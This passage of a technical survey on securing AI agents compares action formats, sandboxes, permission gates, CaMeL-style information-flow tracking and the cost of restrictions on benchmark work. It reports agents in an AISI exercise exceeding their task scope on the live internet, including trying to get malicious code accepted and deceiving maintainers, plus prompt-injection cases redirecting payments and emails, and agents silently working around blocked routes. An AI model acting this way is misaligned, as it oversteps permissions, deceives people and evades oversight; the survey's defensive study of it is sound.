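The version that accepts only structured intents was tested on too few attacks to show that intents halve the attack success rate of a gate on command text, or that allowing commands again undoes part of the gain. Most of the benchmark's 117 attacks are commands, which the intents-only version cannot accept, so only 18 could be tested. Four of those succeeded, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 9% to 45%, a range that includes the results for both neighboring versions in the table.

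Counting the other 99 attacks as failures, for a success rate of 3.4%, would also be misleading. They didn't fit the format because Jing wrote them for a command line, and an attacker facing a system of intents would write intents instead.

Moving from a gate on command text to the full set of checks stopped another 15 attacks, but we can't tell how much the intents contributed because several other features were added at the same time, such as stricter handling of faults. The share of dangerous actions that the system wrongly allowed hardly changed, falling from 31.1% to 29.7%.

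Jing changed one thing at a time in only two comparisons. Checking that a file had not changed since its approval left attack success at 30.8%, as expected, because this check addresses a different danger. It did raise the share of such file changes that the system blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. Adding the sandbox stopped 27 more of the disguised attacks and let through none that had failed before. The only reduction in attack success that can be isolated to a single change therefore came from limiting what actions could reach, with the format unchanged.

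The 7.7%, however, comes from a simplified model of the sandbox. Jing also ran 94 attacks against the real sandbox, in a copy of the system. Of the 66 attacks that tested the sandbox, 5 (7.6%) took effect. The close match is partly luck, because the simplified model had not predicted that any of those 5 would succeed. Three of them deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, where the sandbox permits changes, and only one was a clear escape. In a comparison of 88 attacks with the sandbox on and off, 45 took effect only with it off, and none took effect only with it on. The sandbox very likely does protect the system, though the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

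The sandbox also accounts for every refusal of an ordinary task. The model refused 11 of 54 tasks, or 20.4%. Jing reviewed these cases and found that five were harmless reads that the model had treated as changes, which leaves six, or 11.1%. The gate had approved these six tasks, but they needed to change something that the sandbox protected. Jing attributes the disagreement to a difference between two lists. The gate allowed changes in the workspace and the temporary folder, while the sandbox allowed them only in the current working folder. Better coordination could presumably remove some of these refusals without weakening either check.

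The sandbox's benefit is smaller when false alarms are counted as well as the fall in attack success. It caught 23 percentage points more of the attacks but also refused 11 points more of the ordinary tasks, so the gap between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate grew by 12 points, from 69 to 81.

The zeros in the last column are weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. A system that refuses none of 54 ordinary tasks could still have a false-alarm rate of about 5%, which would mean 50,000 false alarms in the million-action illustration, compared with 400 at a rate of 0.04%. To show with reasonable confidence that a rate is below 0.04%, a tester would need about 7,500 harmless actions in a row without a false alarm. The benchmark is large enough to reveal gross weaknesses in a gate, but far too small to measure the false-alarm rate, which is the rate that matters most when attacks are rare.

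### An experiment on format alone

No published study seems to vary only the action format while keeping the checker fixed. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* offers a possible starting point. It compares agents that have typed tools for reading, editing and searching files and for fetching web pages with agents that have only `bash`, a command line. But the agents with typed tools also keep `bash`, so their range of possible actions is no narrower. According to the paper, the two interfaces also differ in their instructions and in how they track and validate the agent's work, so the comparison doesn't isolate the form of the actions.

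A cleaner experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Collect pairs of harmful and harmless actions that arise from similar requests. In one pair, for example, a branch belongs to the user in the harmless case and to a colleague in the harmful one.
2. Write every action in three formats: as free command text, as a call to a tool with free-text arguments, and as a typed action. All three versions have the same effect and run in the same sandbox.
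3. Give each version to the same checker, with the same user request and the same background facts.
4. Adjust the checker's threshold so that it flags an equal share of harmless actions in every format, then compare the catch rates.
5. Have agents carry out a fresh set of tasks in each format, under the same checker.

Steps 1 to 4 would measure how well the checker can read each format. In step 5, the agents may also behave differently, for instance by trying a forbidden request or choosing another way to finish the job. If typed actions helped only in step 5, the gain would have come from a change in the agents' behavior rather than from clearer records.

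The outcome would depend on which facts each format records. If the typed version has a field for the branch's owner and the command doesn't, the experiment tests the extra fact along with the format. The experimenters should therefore include a fourth version in which the checker reads the ordinary command plus a short report of its effects. Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, sharply reduced false alarms with such a report while keeping the command line. If a report worked as well as typed actions, designers could improve detection without taking the command line away.

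A language model might also read command lines better simply because it has seen more of them in training. Testing several different checkers, including one that applies fixed rules, would help separate this familiarity from the merits of the format. Each model would have to judge every case more than once, because its rulings can vary. Jing had three models judge the same cases five times each, with the settings that should make their answers most consistent, and all five of a model's rulings agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model.

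Some actions will have no typed version, and how the experimenters count them could reverse the result. Suppose that agents with a command line make 100 harmful attempts and the checker catches 60, so 40 do damage. A typed format makes 80 of those attempts impossible, and the checker catches 5 of the other 20, so 15 do damage. The catch rate falls from 60% to 25% because the format removed the attempts that were easiest to catch, even though fewer attempts do damage. The experimenters should report how many harmful attempts each format makes impossible, how many the checker catches, and how many succeed. They should also count the harmless tasks that each format rules out, because a format that permitted no actions would prevent all damage but be useless.

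The experimenters would need roughly 10,000 harmless actions per format to compare false-alarm rates of 0.4% and 0.04%, which would produce about 40 false alarms at the higher rate and 4 at the lower. They could take most of these actions from logs of real work, as Anthropic did when it tested auto mode. Harmful actions are scarcer. Results from one generation of agents also may not hold for the next. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, finds that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent's misbehavior are weakening, some faster than expected.

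## Harm done through permitted actions

In the invented figures for deleting shared branches, a fifth of harmful actions still looked like ordinary work after the tools changed. Such actions use a permitted tool, fit its format and stay within its limits, so enforcing the format more strictly would not stop them. Designers who rely on narrow formats need to know what kinds of harm remain and whether other information can reveal them.

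### Four kinds of permitted harm

A permitted action can do harm through the free text it contains. Many useful actions include text that no list of permitted values can cover, such as the body of an email or a piece of code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a manager. Before it reads anything untrusted, the assistant fixes its plan to read the calendar and then email the manager. Someone who can add a calendar entry can still put anything they like in the email, though they can't add a step to the plan or change the recipient. The forged signing key in `src/auth/keys.py` also did its harm through free text, in that case code.

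An agent can also do harm by using a permitted action on the wrong target. In one AgentDojo banking task, a user wants to send a friend the excess from a dinner payment, so the agent needs the tool for sending money. *MetaPermit* (2026) pairs this task with an attack that uses the same tool to send 0.01 to a different account. The payment's subject line discloses the friend's account number, which is what the attacker wants, so a cap on the amount wouldn't help.

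An agent can also pick the wrong target when no attacker is involved. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest matching name, which could have belonged to someone else.

Uploading code raises the same problem. As Anthropic points out, the same push can be routine or a leak, depending on its destination. The command may name the destination without showing who can read it. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, auto mode's classifier treats a repository as private unless its host and name suggest otherwise or something the classifier can read shows that it is public. Under the guide, even a private destination doesn't justify uploading passwords or personal data.

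Some actions, such as overwriting the history of a branch (force-pushing), are harmful only if the user didn't agree to them. Most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined were of this kind. The classifier recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. In one case, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), which doesn't mention force-pushing. The classifier also sometimes treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A typed `force_push` action would not have helped either, because the classifier had already identified what the command did.

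Users can state their consent in advance, but broad categories don't capture it well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category of action. Three categories contained both actions the task required and actions that went too far, so "allow" could let through unwanted actions and "never" could block useful ones. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran under these policies, users had approved 133 when the agent asked. Every private-data action in the simulated day was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing useful in that category, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it.

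An agent can cause harm through a series of steps that are each ordinary. For example, it can leak a customer file by reading it and then sending its contents in an email. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) notes that access control can prevent a category of action but not a sequence of actions.

Small disclosures that are each permitted can also reveal too much in total. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, gave an agent a calendar task with a limit on how much it could share in total. Every disclosure passed its own check, but the total went over the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the user's purpose, the total still went over in 20 of 60 runs, which is no measurable improvement. A guard that kept a running total prevented every breach of the limit and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. The agent ran on Qwen3-30B,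 a small open model. An agent that ran on Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit, with or without a guard.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

A July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) showed that agents can take unsanctioned actions on the live internet without breaking out of their sandbox. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 such actions, directed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run.

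In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. A maintainer refused the code. Others of the 19 actions targeted AI systems that might read what the agent had left online. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

None of the agents escaped the sandbox. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so the models differed from the public versions. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this kind of case an "authority failure" to distinguish it from cases where an agent breaks out of its isolation.

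The agents were trying to complete their task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led them to believe they couldn't solve the challenge within its intended scope. In other runs, they went beyond it even though they had all the instructions they needed. Nobody had told them not to act on the open internet. AISI is still investigating to what extent they believed the scenario was fictional.

On balance, the incident supports narrower permissions. The agents needed internet access for downloads, and a proxy can allow downloads while refusing requests that post or upload. An allowlist of hosts alone might not have been enough, because much of the activity took place on GitHub, which is also a common source of tools. AISI is now adding finer network controls to its cyber exercises, along with monitoring that can block actions during a run. In July it relied on general security monitoring, which detected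 unusual outgoing traffic three days after the behavior began. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour.

### Tracking where each argument came from

In the dinner-payment attack, the two payments differ in where the account number came from. The user supplied the friend's, while the attacker's came from text that the agent read. AgentCap checks the origin of a few protected arguments. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, tracks the origin of every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works, and the dinner payment can serve as an example:

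1. A *privileged* model reads the user's request, but nothing that the tools return. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python: get the recent transactions, work out the excess, send it to the friend.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter gives that text to a second, *quarantined* model. This model has no tools and returns a value of a fixed kind, such as an amount.
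4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with who may read it. A value that depends on others carries their labels too.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

An instruction planted in a transaction can't add a second payment, because the privileged model finished the plan without the instruction in its input. At most, the instruction can change a value that the quarantined model returns. The policy in step 5 is meant to catch such a change.

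The policy can also stop honest work. Nikolaou and colleagues give a sample rule for payments:

*AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))*.

*AG* means "at every point on every possible path", and a *tainted* value is one that derives from untrusted data. The rule would block a payment to the attacker's account. If the bank's transaction records count as untrusted, it would also block the repayment the user asked for, because the agent has to calculate the amount from those records. A label shows where a value came from, but not whether it is correct. CaMeL also doesn't stop a planted calendar entry from altering the text of the manager's email.

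Overly strict policies of this kind may help explain CaMeL's main drawback, which is that it completes fewer tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 37.5% of AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policies on, about half as many as with them off. CaMeL is also slower. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the second model roughly doubles the number of model calls, and a task that involves reading ten emails can take more than ten seconds. In internal tests, reusing plans already known to be safe and extracting structured data with ordinary software instead of a model cut the time and the amount of text processed by up to half.

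Later systems reduce these drawbacks. Randori, the system in *The LLMbda Calculus*, completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies on, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) give each tool, agent and database fixed labels and write rules for how information may flow between them. Their system, SEAgent, stopped every attack in its benchmarks and completed tasks as often as an unprotected agent. However, Ji, Wu and colleagues assume that an agent exceeds its authority only when an attacker prompts it to. The agents in AISI's exercise did so without an attacker, as overeager agents do.

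Information can also influence an action without appearing in it. An agent might read a secret and choose between two harmless messages based on it, so that none of the secret's text reaches the output. Fides, another information-flow system from 2025, labels data by confidentiality and trustworthiness, but its designers say it doesn't prevent this. NeuroTaint, the tracker in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), detected 37 of 40 such cases, while Fides detected 17. In 140 cases where the untrusted text had no influence, NeuroTaint raised 1 false alarm and Fides raised 94. But NeuroTaint flagged all 14 harmless cases in which several sources covered overlapping topics, while Fides flagged 9.

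Labels must also carry over when one agent passes work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that text which one CaMeL agent treats as untrusted data can reach a second agent as part of its instructions. The system as a whole is then insecure, even though each agent follows CaMeL's rules. The paper's solution is to send instructions and data through separate channels. In its benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with the separate channels. Attacks in this benchmark therefore did exploit the weakness between agents, but only rarely.

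### What may inform and what may authorize

An agent may have no right to use an argument even when its origin is well documented. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of attacker-controlled documentation that labels an outside address an "audit" endpoint. The agent can use the documentation to understand the project, but the label doesn't entitle it to send the user's reports to that address. Qin and colleagues call the mistake of treating such information as permission *authority confusion*. Under their rule, anything the agent reads may inform its reasoning, but only the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent may authorize an effect.

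AIRGuard applies the rule before each tool call:

1. It translates the call into a common form that gives the kind of action, its target, its expected effect, and the document or tool result that most directly prompted it.
2. It compares the action with a grant of authority. The grant records who issued it, which actions and targets it covers, and when it expires. A web page or tool result can't issue a grant, and the grant for a single step can narrow the grant for the whole task but never widen it.
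3. For sensitive actions, it estimates the risk, for instance by inspecting a script to see whether it reads credentials.
4. It chooses one of seven responses. These range from allowing the action to blocking it, and include asking the user and running the action in a sandbox. A high risk can make the response stricter, but a low risk can't authorize an action outside the grant.
5. It records the action and its result, so that it can treat an upload with more suspicion if the agent read a secret earlier.

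Qin and colleagues tested AIRGuard on two benchmarks. AgentTrap hides attacks in add-on skills and scripts, and DTAP-150 covers work with files, code, finance, law and telecoms.

| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with AIRGuard | Harmless tasks completed, without and with AIRGuard |
|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap, Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3% → 5.5% | 88% → 84% |
| AgentTrap, GPT-5.3-codex | 63.7% → 9.9% | 94% → 94% |
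| DTAP-150, Sonnet 4.6 | 7% → 1% | 90% → 72% |
| DTAP-150, GPT-5.3-codex | 27% → 3% | 90% → 78% |

The protection had few drawbacks on AgentTrap. On DTAP-150, Sonnet 4.6 resisted most attacks without help, so AIRGuard had fewer left to prevent. Out of 100 attacks, it stopped 6 that would otherwise have succeeded, but the agent finished only 36 of 50 harmless tasks, down from 45. Enforcement outside the model accounted for most of the benefit. When Qin and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on DTAP-150, putting the policy only in the prompt lowered attack success from 22% to 17%, while the full system lowered it to 4%.

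Some of AIRGuard's protection seems to come from blunt limits rather than from judgments about authority. In one AgentTrap case, an attacker wanted the agent to produce a misleading ranking of vendors. AIRGuard blocked the agent's first request, which was to read a list of vendors, but allowed it to read seven other files. The attack failed because the agent never produced any ranking. Of the 17 AgentTrap attacks that still succeeded against two GPT models, 11 did so because AIRGuard didn't detect that the decisive action was dangerous.

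AIRGuard can exclude web pages as a source of authority, but it still has to infer from the user's own words what the user has consented to, as auto mode's classifier does.

### Checking sequences of calls

A checker that looks at whole sequences of actions can detect a missing or misplaced step. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns what a normal sequence looks like from records of past runs. In the paper's example, a clinic's agent suggests which departments a patient should visit. It normally looks up keywords for the symptoms, analyzes the patient's description and then calls a tool for each relevant department.

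TraceAegis first checks the order of the calls. It would flag a run that called a department's tool before looking up the symptoms, but it allows calls to the departments' tools in any order because their order varied in past runs. It then checks whether the calls make sense together. A run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would pass the first check but fail the second. Both checks need only the inputs and outputs of the tools, which a gateway can record without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning.

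Liu and colleagues built two test sets, for healthcare and corporate purchasing, each with 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. TraceAegis had F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of abnormal runs caught. Nearly one run in five was abnormal, far more than a clinic would expect, so a larger share of alarms would be false in everyday use. The method also depends on the agent's work following a regular pattern, so it suits a clinic's agent better than a programmer's.

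If the agent commits to a plan in advance, software can check the whole plan before any action runs. CaMeLoT does this for the programs that CaMeL's privileged model writes. Suppose a company requires its incident-response team to approve disconnecting any computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when the plan reached the disconnection, perhaps after a long analysis. CaMeLoT checks every path through the plan first and returns any path that breaks the rule, so that the model can add the approval step. Because it simplifies loops to keep the number of paths finite, it may reject some safe plans.

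### Why approving each action is not enough

A checker that judges one run at a time cannot enforce some policies, even if it sees the whole run. Pandey and colleagues prove this with the example of an assistant that arranges a team meeting. The assistant may share when the user is free or busy, but not why. In one run, a busy hour is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same hour is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Both slots are free in both runs, so each offer is acceptable by itself. But the choice of slot depends on the interview, so it reveals something about why the user is busy.

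For a run *t*, let *D(t)* be the private information that the assistant may use, here the free and busy times, and let *α(t)* be what it discloses. For any two runs *t* and *t′* with the same request, the policy requires that

*if D(t) = D(t′), then α(t) = α(t′)*.

A single run can't break this rule, because a violation requires two runs that disclose different things. A checker that sees one run at a time and never flags a compliant run will therefore flag nothing and miss every violation. Replacing the checker with a more capable model doesn't help, because the proof doesn't depend on how the checker decides.

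To detect such violations, a checker must either compare runs, live or in a later audit, or accept false alarms. For example, it could block every message the assistant sends after reading why the user is busy, but this would also block honest messages. None of the six existing defenses surveyed by Pandey and colleagues, which include CaMeL and Fides, compares runs. The survey relies on the defenses' published designs rather than tests of the software.

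Pandey and colleagues also had nine language models judge the meeting example one action at a time, in 30 trials each. Eight approved every action. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked something in 3 trials, but also in 1 trial of a harmless version. When the models saw both runs together, eight flagged the pair every time, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17 of 30 trials.

The proof doesn't show that agents often leak information this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't in any of 80 trials, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3.7%. Designers can prevent the leak without detecting it by giving the assistant a calendar tool that returns only "free" or "busy" for each slot. The assistant then can't react to the interview because it doesn't know about it, but for the same reason it can't help by, for example, leaving the user time to prepare.

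### Which look-alikes remain

A better format helps when the harmful and harmless versions of an action differ in a fact that software can look up, such as who owns a job, whether a repository is public, which source supplied an account number or how much the agent has already shared. Designers can also replace some free text with templates. An assistant that sends schedules could fill in only times and room numbers, so an attacker could falsify a time but not write a message.

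Consent is harder to record, because a confirmation shows only that the user clicked. A tool that required the user to confirm the exact branch before a force-push would give the checker a clear approval, but the paid testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

Other harmful actions look identical to harmless ones in the record and differ only in purpose. An assistant's offer of slot 11 looks the same whether the assistant chose it arbitrarily, followed a planted instruction or reacted to the interview. Similarly, a language model that reads the false claim of a broken lamp can only guess whether the customer is lying, though the shop's refund rules still limit the loss.

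## What restrictions cost in finished work, time and money

Many defenses that reduce harm also stop legitimate work, as AgentCap, CaMeL and the sandbox in Jing's benchmark did. But those results come from security tests, where most of the ordinary tasks are short. Restrictions may hinder agents more on long jobs that require installing software, fetching data and recovering from errors.

### The same 89 tasks under tighter limits

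Davidovich and colleagues built Boundary-Bench to measure this cost. They used the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which an agent works at a command line to build software, train models or set up servers. Each task ran at three policy levels:

- *Control.* The agent has administrator rights, open internet access and a writable file system.
- *Non-root.* The agent runs as an ordinary user, with no other added limits on files or the network.
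- *High.* The agent also can't reach any internet domain outside a list of 205, which includes the main code hosts and package registries. System files and most of the home folder are read-only, and the agent has no way to regain administrator rights.

Twelve model-harness pairs attempted every task three times at every level, for 9,612 trials in all. Nobody told the agents about the limits, so an agent found a limit only when a command failed with an ordinary error message.

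In all twelve pairs, the high level lowered the task success rate, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and raised the cost per task, by 16% to 167%. The table shows five of the pairs.

| Model and harness | Tasks finished, control → high | Change in cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0% → 74.9% | +167% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 83.9% → 74.2% | +29% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 77.5% → 65.2% | +35% |
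| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9% → 53.9% | +16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 73.4% → 55.1% | +21% |

Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but by far the largest rise in cost. Each task had three trials, so small differences between pairs may be noise.

Part of this loss was unavoidable, because the high level makes seven of the tasks impossible. Six require writing to a protected location, such as `/usr/local/bin`. The seventh needs a file from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, which isn't on the list. Davidovich and colleagues confirmed that the other 82 tasks can be solved within the policy, though they had to write the solutions to 32 themselves. They also corrected five automatic graders, some of which looked for a finished program only in places where the agent could no longer put it. On these 82 tasks, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%.

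Most of that fall came from removing administrator rights. The non-root level alone lowered the success rate to 66.9%, and the limits on files and domains lowered it only another 1.8 points. An allowlist of domains may therefore have little effect on the success rate of an agent that already runs as an ordinary user. But the study didn't test the allowlist by itself, and the levels overlap, since an ordinary user already can't change most system files.

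The loss also came mostly from tasks whose usual solution the policy blocks. Terminal-Bench supplies a reference solution for each task, and 50 of these still worked at the high level. On those tasks, agents' success rate fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be noise. On the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and the average cost rose to about 2.6 times the original. The two groups were about equally hard without restrictions. An organization could therefore predict which tasks a policy will make harder by replaying known solutions under it before running any agent.

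### Detours around blocked routes

Agents seldom gave up when a limit blocked them. On the 82 solvable tasks, the share of runs that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that ended with a wrong answer rose from 12.8% to 15.5%. The share that stopped early barely changed, from 2.4% to 2.7%. An agent that stopped and reported the obstacle would have failed at lower cost, and a person could then have decided whether to lift the limit.

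To find the source of the extra cost, Davidovich and colleagues ran two tasks 100 times each at the control and high levels, using GPT-5.6 Luna. The median cost of a run roughly tripled on both tasks. The success rate stayed at 84% on the first task, building a C compiler, but fell from 90% to 29% on the second, training an image classifier. Almost all of the extra cost came from workarounds, in which the agent rebuilt a set of tools from source code or looked for substitute data.

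Agents can work around a restriction and still fail the task, as happened in one statistics task. The agents needed an add-on for the language R, but R's main package site was off limits in 31 of 36 trials. They tried one mirror after another until they found the add-on in a permitted Ubuntu repository, and nearly all of them then calculated the right answer. But each had installed the add-on in a private folder where a new R session couldn't find it. The grader opened a new session, so every trial failed.

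These detours broke no rule because they used permitted hosts and folders, but they make refusals less useful as a warning. A third of the 2,051 high-level trials with complete records contained at least one refused action. Trials that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 network refusals, partly because package installers can retry automatically. If every refusal set off an alarm, most alarms would come from agents looking for software. Refusals are better warnings when the limits closely fit the job, as they do for the refund agent.

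Boundary-Bench measures how the limits affect finished work, time and money, but not how much harm they prevent. These effects might also be smaller if an organization installed the necessary software in advance and told the agent which hosts and folders it may use. Neither happened in these tests, and many Terminal-Bench tasks involve installing or building something.

For one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the choice of harness mattered even more than the policy. With no restrictions, it finished 71.9% of tasks in Codex but only 34.5% in Grok Build. Switching harnesses changed the prompts, tools and interface together, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

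### Writing code or calling fixed tools

Other researchers have compared action formats more directly, by having agents either write code or call tools one at a time. Suppose a shop issued 600 refunds last month, and its manager asks which customers had three or more. An agent that calls tools one at a time might fetch the records in twelve calls and then read all 600 to count each customer's refunds. If the agent can write code, a short loop can fetch the records, do the counting and print the names of the four customers.

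Anthropic explains that code is more efficient than ordinary tool calls because each call requires another full pass through the model, and each result stays in the text the model reads, whether or not it is useful. Loops, conditions and data handling are also easier to express in code. *From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (2026) adds that one environment for running code replaces an unlimited number of narrow tools that designers would otherwise have to build. However, they then need a sandbox and a model that reliably writes correct code.

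CodeAct (2024), the best-known early comparison of code with fixed tool calls, reported up to 20% higher success and 30% fewer turns with code on jobs that combine several tools. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 14 newer models on 309 requests. Code matched or beat fixed calls for 11 of the models, and the largest gain was 10.6 points. The other three, all older OpenAI models, lost 19.7 to 26.9 points because they wrote line breaks incorrectly, so their longer scripts didn't run. On average, code also scored 14.1 points lower than fixed calls on two groups of requests that required several independent actions.

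The advantage of code grew with the length of the job. In chains of at least 12 dependent calls, code led by 18.8 points. In the fixed format, Claude Sonnet 5 began to leave calls out when it had to issue more than about 70 at once, but with code it still issued all 100. However, the tools in these tests only recorded their arguments, so the results show how well models write calls, not how well they finish real work.

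*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) comes closer to measuring how much a narrow format reduces task success. An early version of its system, Baya, turned each request into a plan with fixed fields. These plans could filter, repeat and branch using only a small set of operations. The later version writes a Python program instead. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, average success on four websites rose from 66.9% to 82.4%. The gain was 28.0 points on a shop's administration site but only 1.9 on a discussion forum, where the fixed plans already worked well.

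For coding agents, the format has much less effect on success. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex with three sets of tools: the usual set, a command line with tools for reading files, and a single tool that runs code. Success rates on 93 computing tasks and 100 software repairs differed by less than three percentage points. The single tool cut costs by about 25% for Claude Code on the computing tasks and about 20% for Codex on the repairs. Costs did not differ significantly in the other two comparisons, although Claude Code wrote 40% more text during repairs, probably because it had to write every edit as a script. All three sets let the agent run code, so these results don't show that typed actions alone would be enough.

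Companies have also reported better results from agents with fewer tools. Vercel (2025), a web-hosting company, removed most of the specialized tools from an agent that answers questions about company data and gave it a command line instead. In Vercel's own test, the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%, and it used fewer steps and tokens (the pieces of text that providers usually charge for). GitHub cut the default tools of its Copilot agent from 40 to 13 and added a system for selecting relevant tools. Its success rate on coding benchmarks rose by 2 to 5 percentage points, and its average response time fell by 400 milliseconds.

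Giving an agent fewer tools doesn't necessarily limit what it can do. Vercel's agent ended up with a single tool, but that tool can do almost anything, so the company's result supports general tools over typed actions. Copilot's result supports hiding tools that a job doesn't need, which risk-aware gating also does for safety.

### Why a script is harder to check

The freedom that makes code efficient also hides what it will do. Consider a script that removes old branches:

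```
for branch in find_branches("old-*"):
    delete_branch(branch)
```

As with a free-text pattern, a checker that reads these two lines can't determine which branches they will delete, because that depends on what `find_branches` returns when the script runs. One approval would cover every deletion. With fixed calls, the checker would receive each deletion separately, with the branch's name.

Designers can recover much of this information if the script runs in a sandbox and can reach outside it only through typed tools. A gateway can then check each `delete_branch` call as the script makes it. The method in Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* suits this design because the model's code runs in a container and calls the developer's tools from there. Anthropic reports that adding it to basic search tools improved results on two web research benchmarks, so a design like this can keep some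 of the benefit of code.

This arrangement also keeps some planted instructions away from the model, because an instruction hidden in one of the 600 refund records would reach it only if the script printed that record. But a refusal partway through the loop leaves some branches deleted and others not. Asking the user about each branch would bring back the interruptions that the script was meant to avoid. A gateway could instead collect the full list of deletions and ask the user once, before any of them happens.

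### When a designed interface raises success

Supporters of narrow tools can point out that a good interface sometimes helps the agent. In 2024, SWE-agent gave a coding agent structured tools for working with files. According to Yang, Yu and Desell, these tools raised success on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, by 10.7 points over a plain command line. Newer models seem to need less such help. A later program, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code and offers only a command line, yet it solves more than 74% of a checked subset of SWE-bench.

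The newer results don't show that a command line is necessary, either. Claude Opus 5, for instance, did about as well in Claude Code without the shell. For a strong model doing familiar programming work, several interfaces seem good enough, so designers have some room to choose the one that is easiest to check.

Small details of an interface can still affect how well agents do. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) tested agents that call tools from code and varied whether each tool's description declared the form of its results. This changed success by up to 40 points for some agents but made no such difference for others. An agent that knows a tool returns a list of orders, each with an amount in cents, can write the next line without a trial call. Declaring results this way doesn't remove any permitted action. It could also let software scan a script for calls that don't match the declarations, though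 *Beyond Plain MCP* leaves that for future work.

A well-designed interface can therefore make up for some of what an agent loses when its list of actions is narrowed, but it can't supply a missing action that the task needs.

### Defenses that block necessary steps

In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tasks whose necessary steps become clear only along the way. The benchmark's 60 tasks cover shopping, software projects and daily life, and average about seven steps. Each includes a helpful instruction from a third party that the agent must follow, such as a bank's request to enter a code it has sent by email. By their count, only 6 of the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo require an agent to change its plan partway through.

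The table shows four of the ten defenses tested. *Tool Filter* selects the tools for a task before the agent starts. *Progent* updates the agent's permissions as it works. *DRIFT* makes a plan in advance, but a validator can approve departures from it. Success is the share of tasks finished when there is no attack.

| Defense | GPT-4o: tasks finished / attacks that succeeded | Claude Sonnet 4.5: tasks finished / attacks that succeeded |
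|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% / 37.8% | 71.7% / 0.9% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% / 4.2% | 0% / 0% |
| CaMeL | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% / 1.7% | 16.7% / 0.2% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% / 0.8% | 28.3% / 0.2% |

DRIFT prevented nearly all of the attacks on GPT-4o but reduced the work it finished by almost half. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted most of the attacks unaided, so the same defense prevented fewer than one successful attack per hundred attempts, yet it lowered the model's success rate by 43 points. These attacks were simple, however. When Li and colleagues adapted attacks to each scenario, 3.0% succeeded against the undefended Claude model, and more determined attackers might do better.

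Li and colleagues attribute CaMeL's zero to its fixed plan, which cannot respond to what the agent finds, and they designed every task to require such a response. CaMeL also depends on policies written for the specific tools in use. *AutoDojo* (2026) left it out of its tests on these tasks because each group of tasks would need extensive policies. The zero shows that CaMeL doesn't work on such tasks out of the box, but a team with time to write policies might still benefit from it. Li and colleagues also told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, although in practice asking could rescue some blocked tasks.

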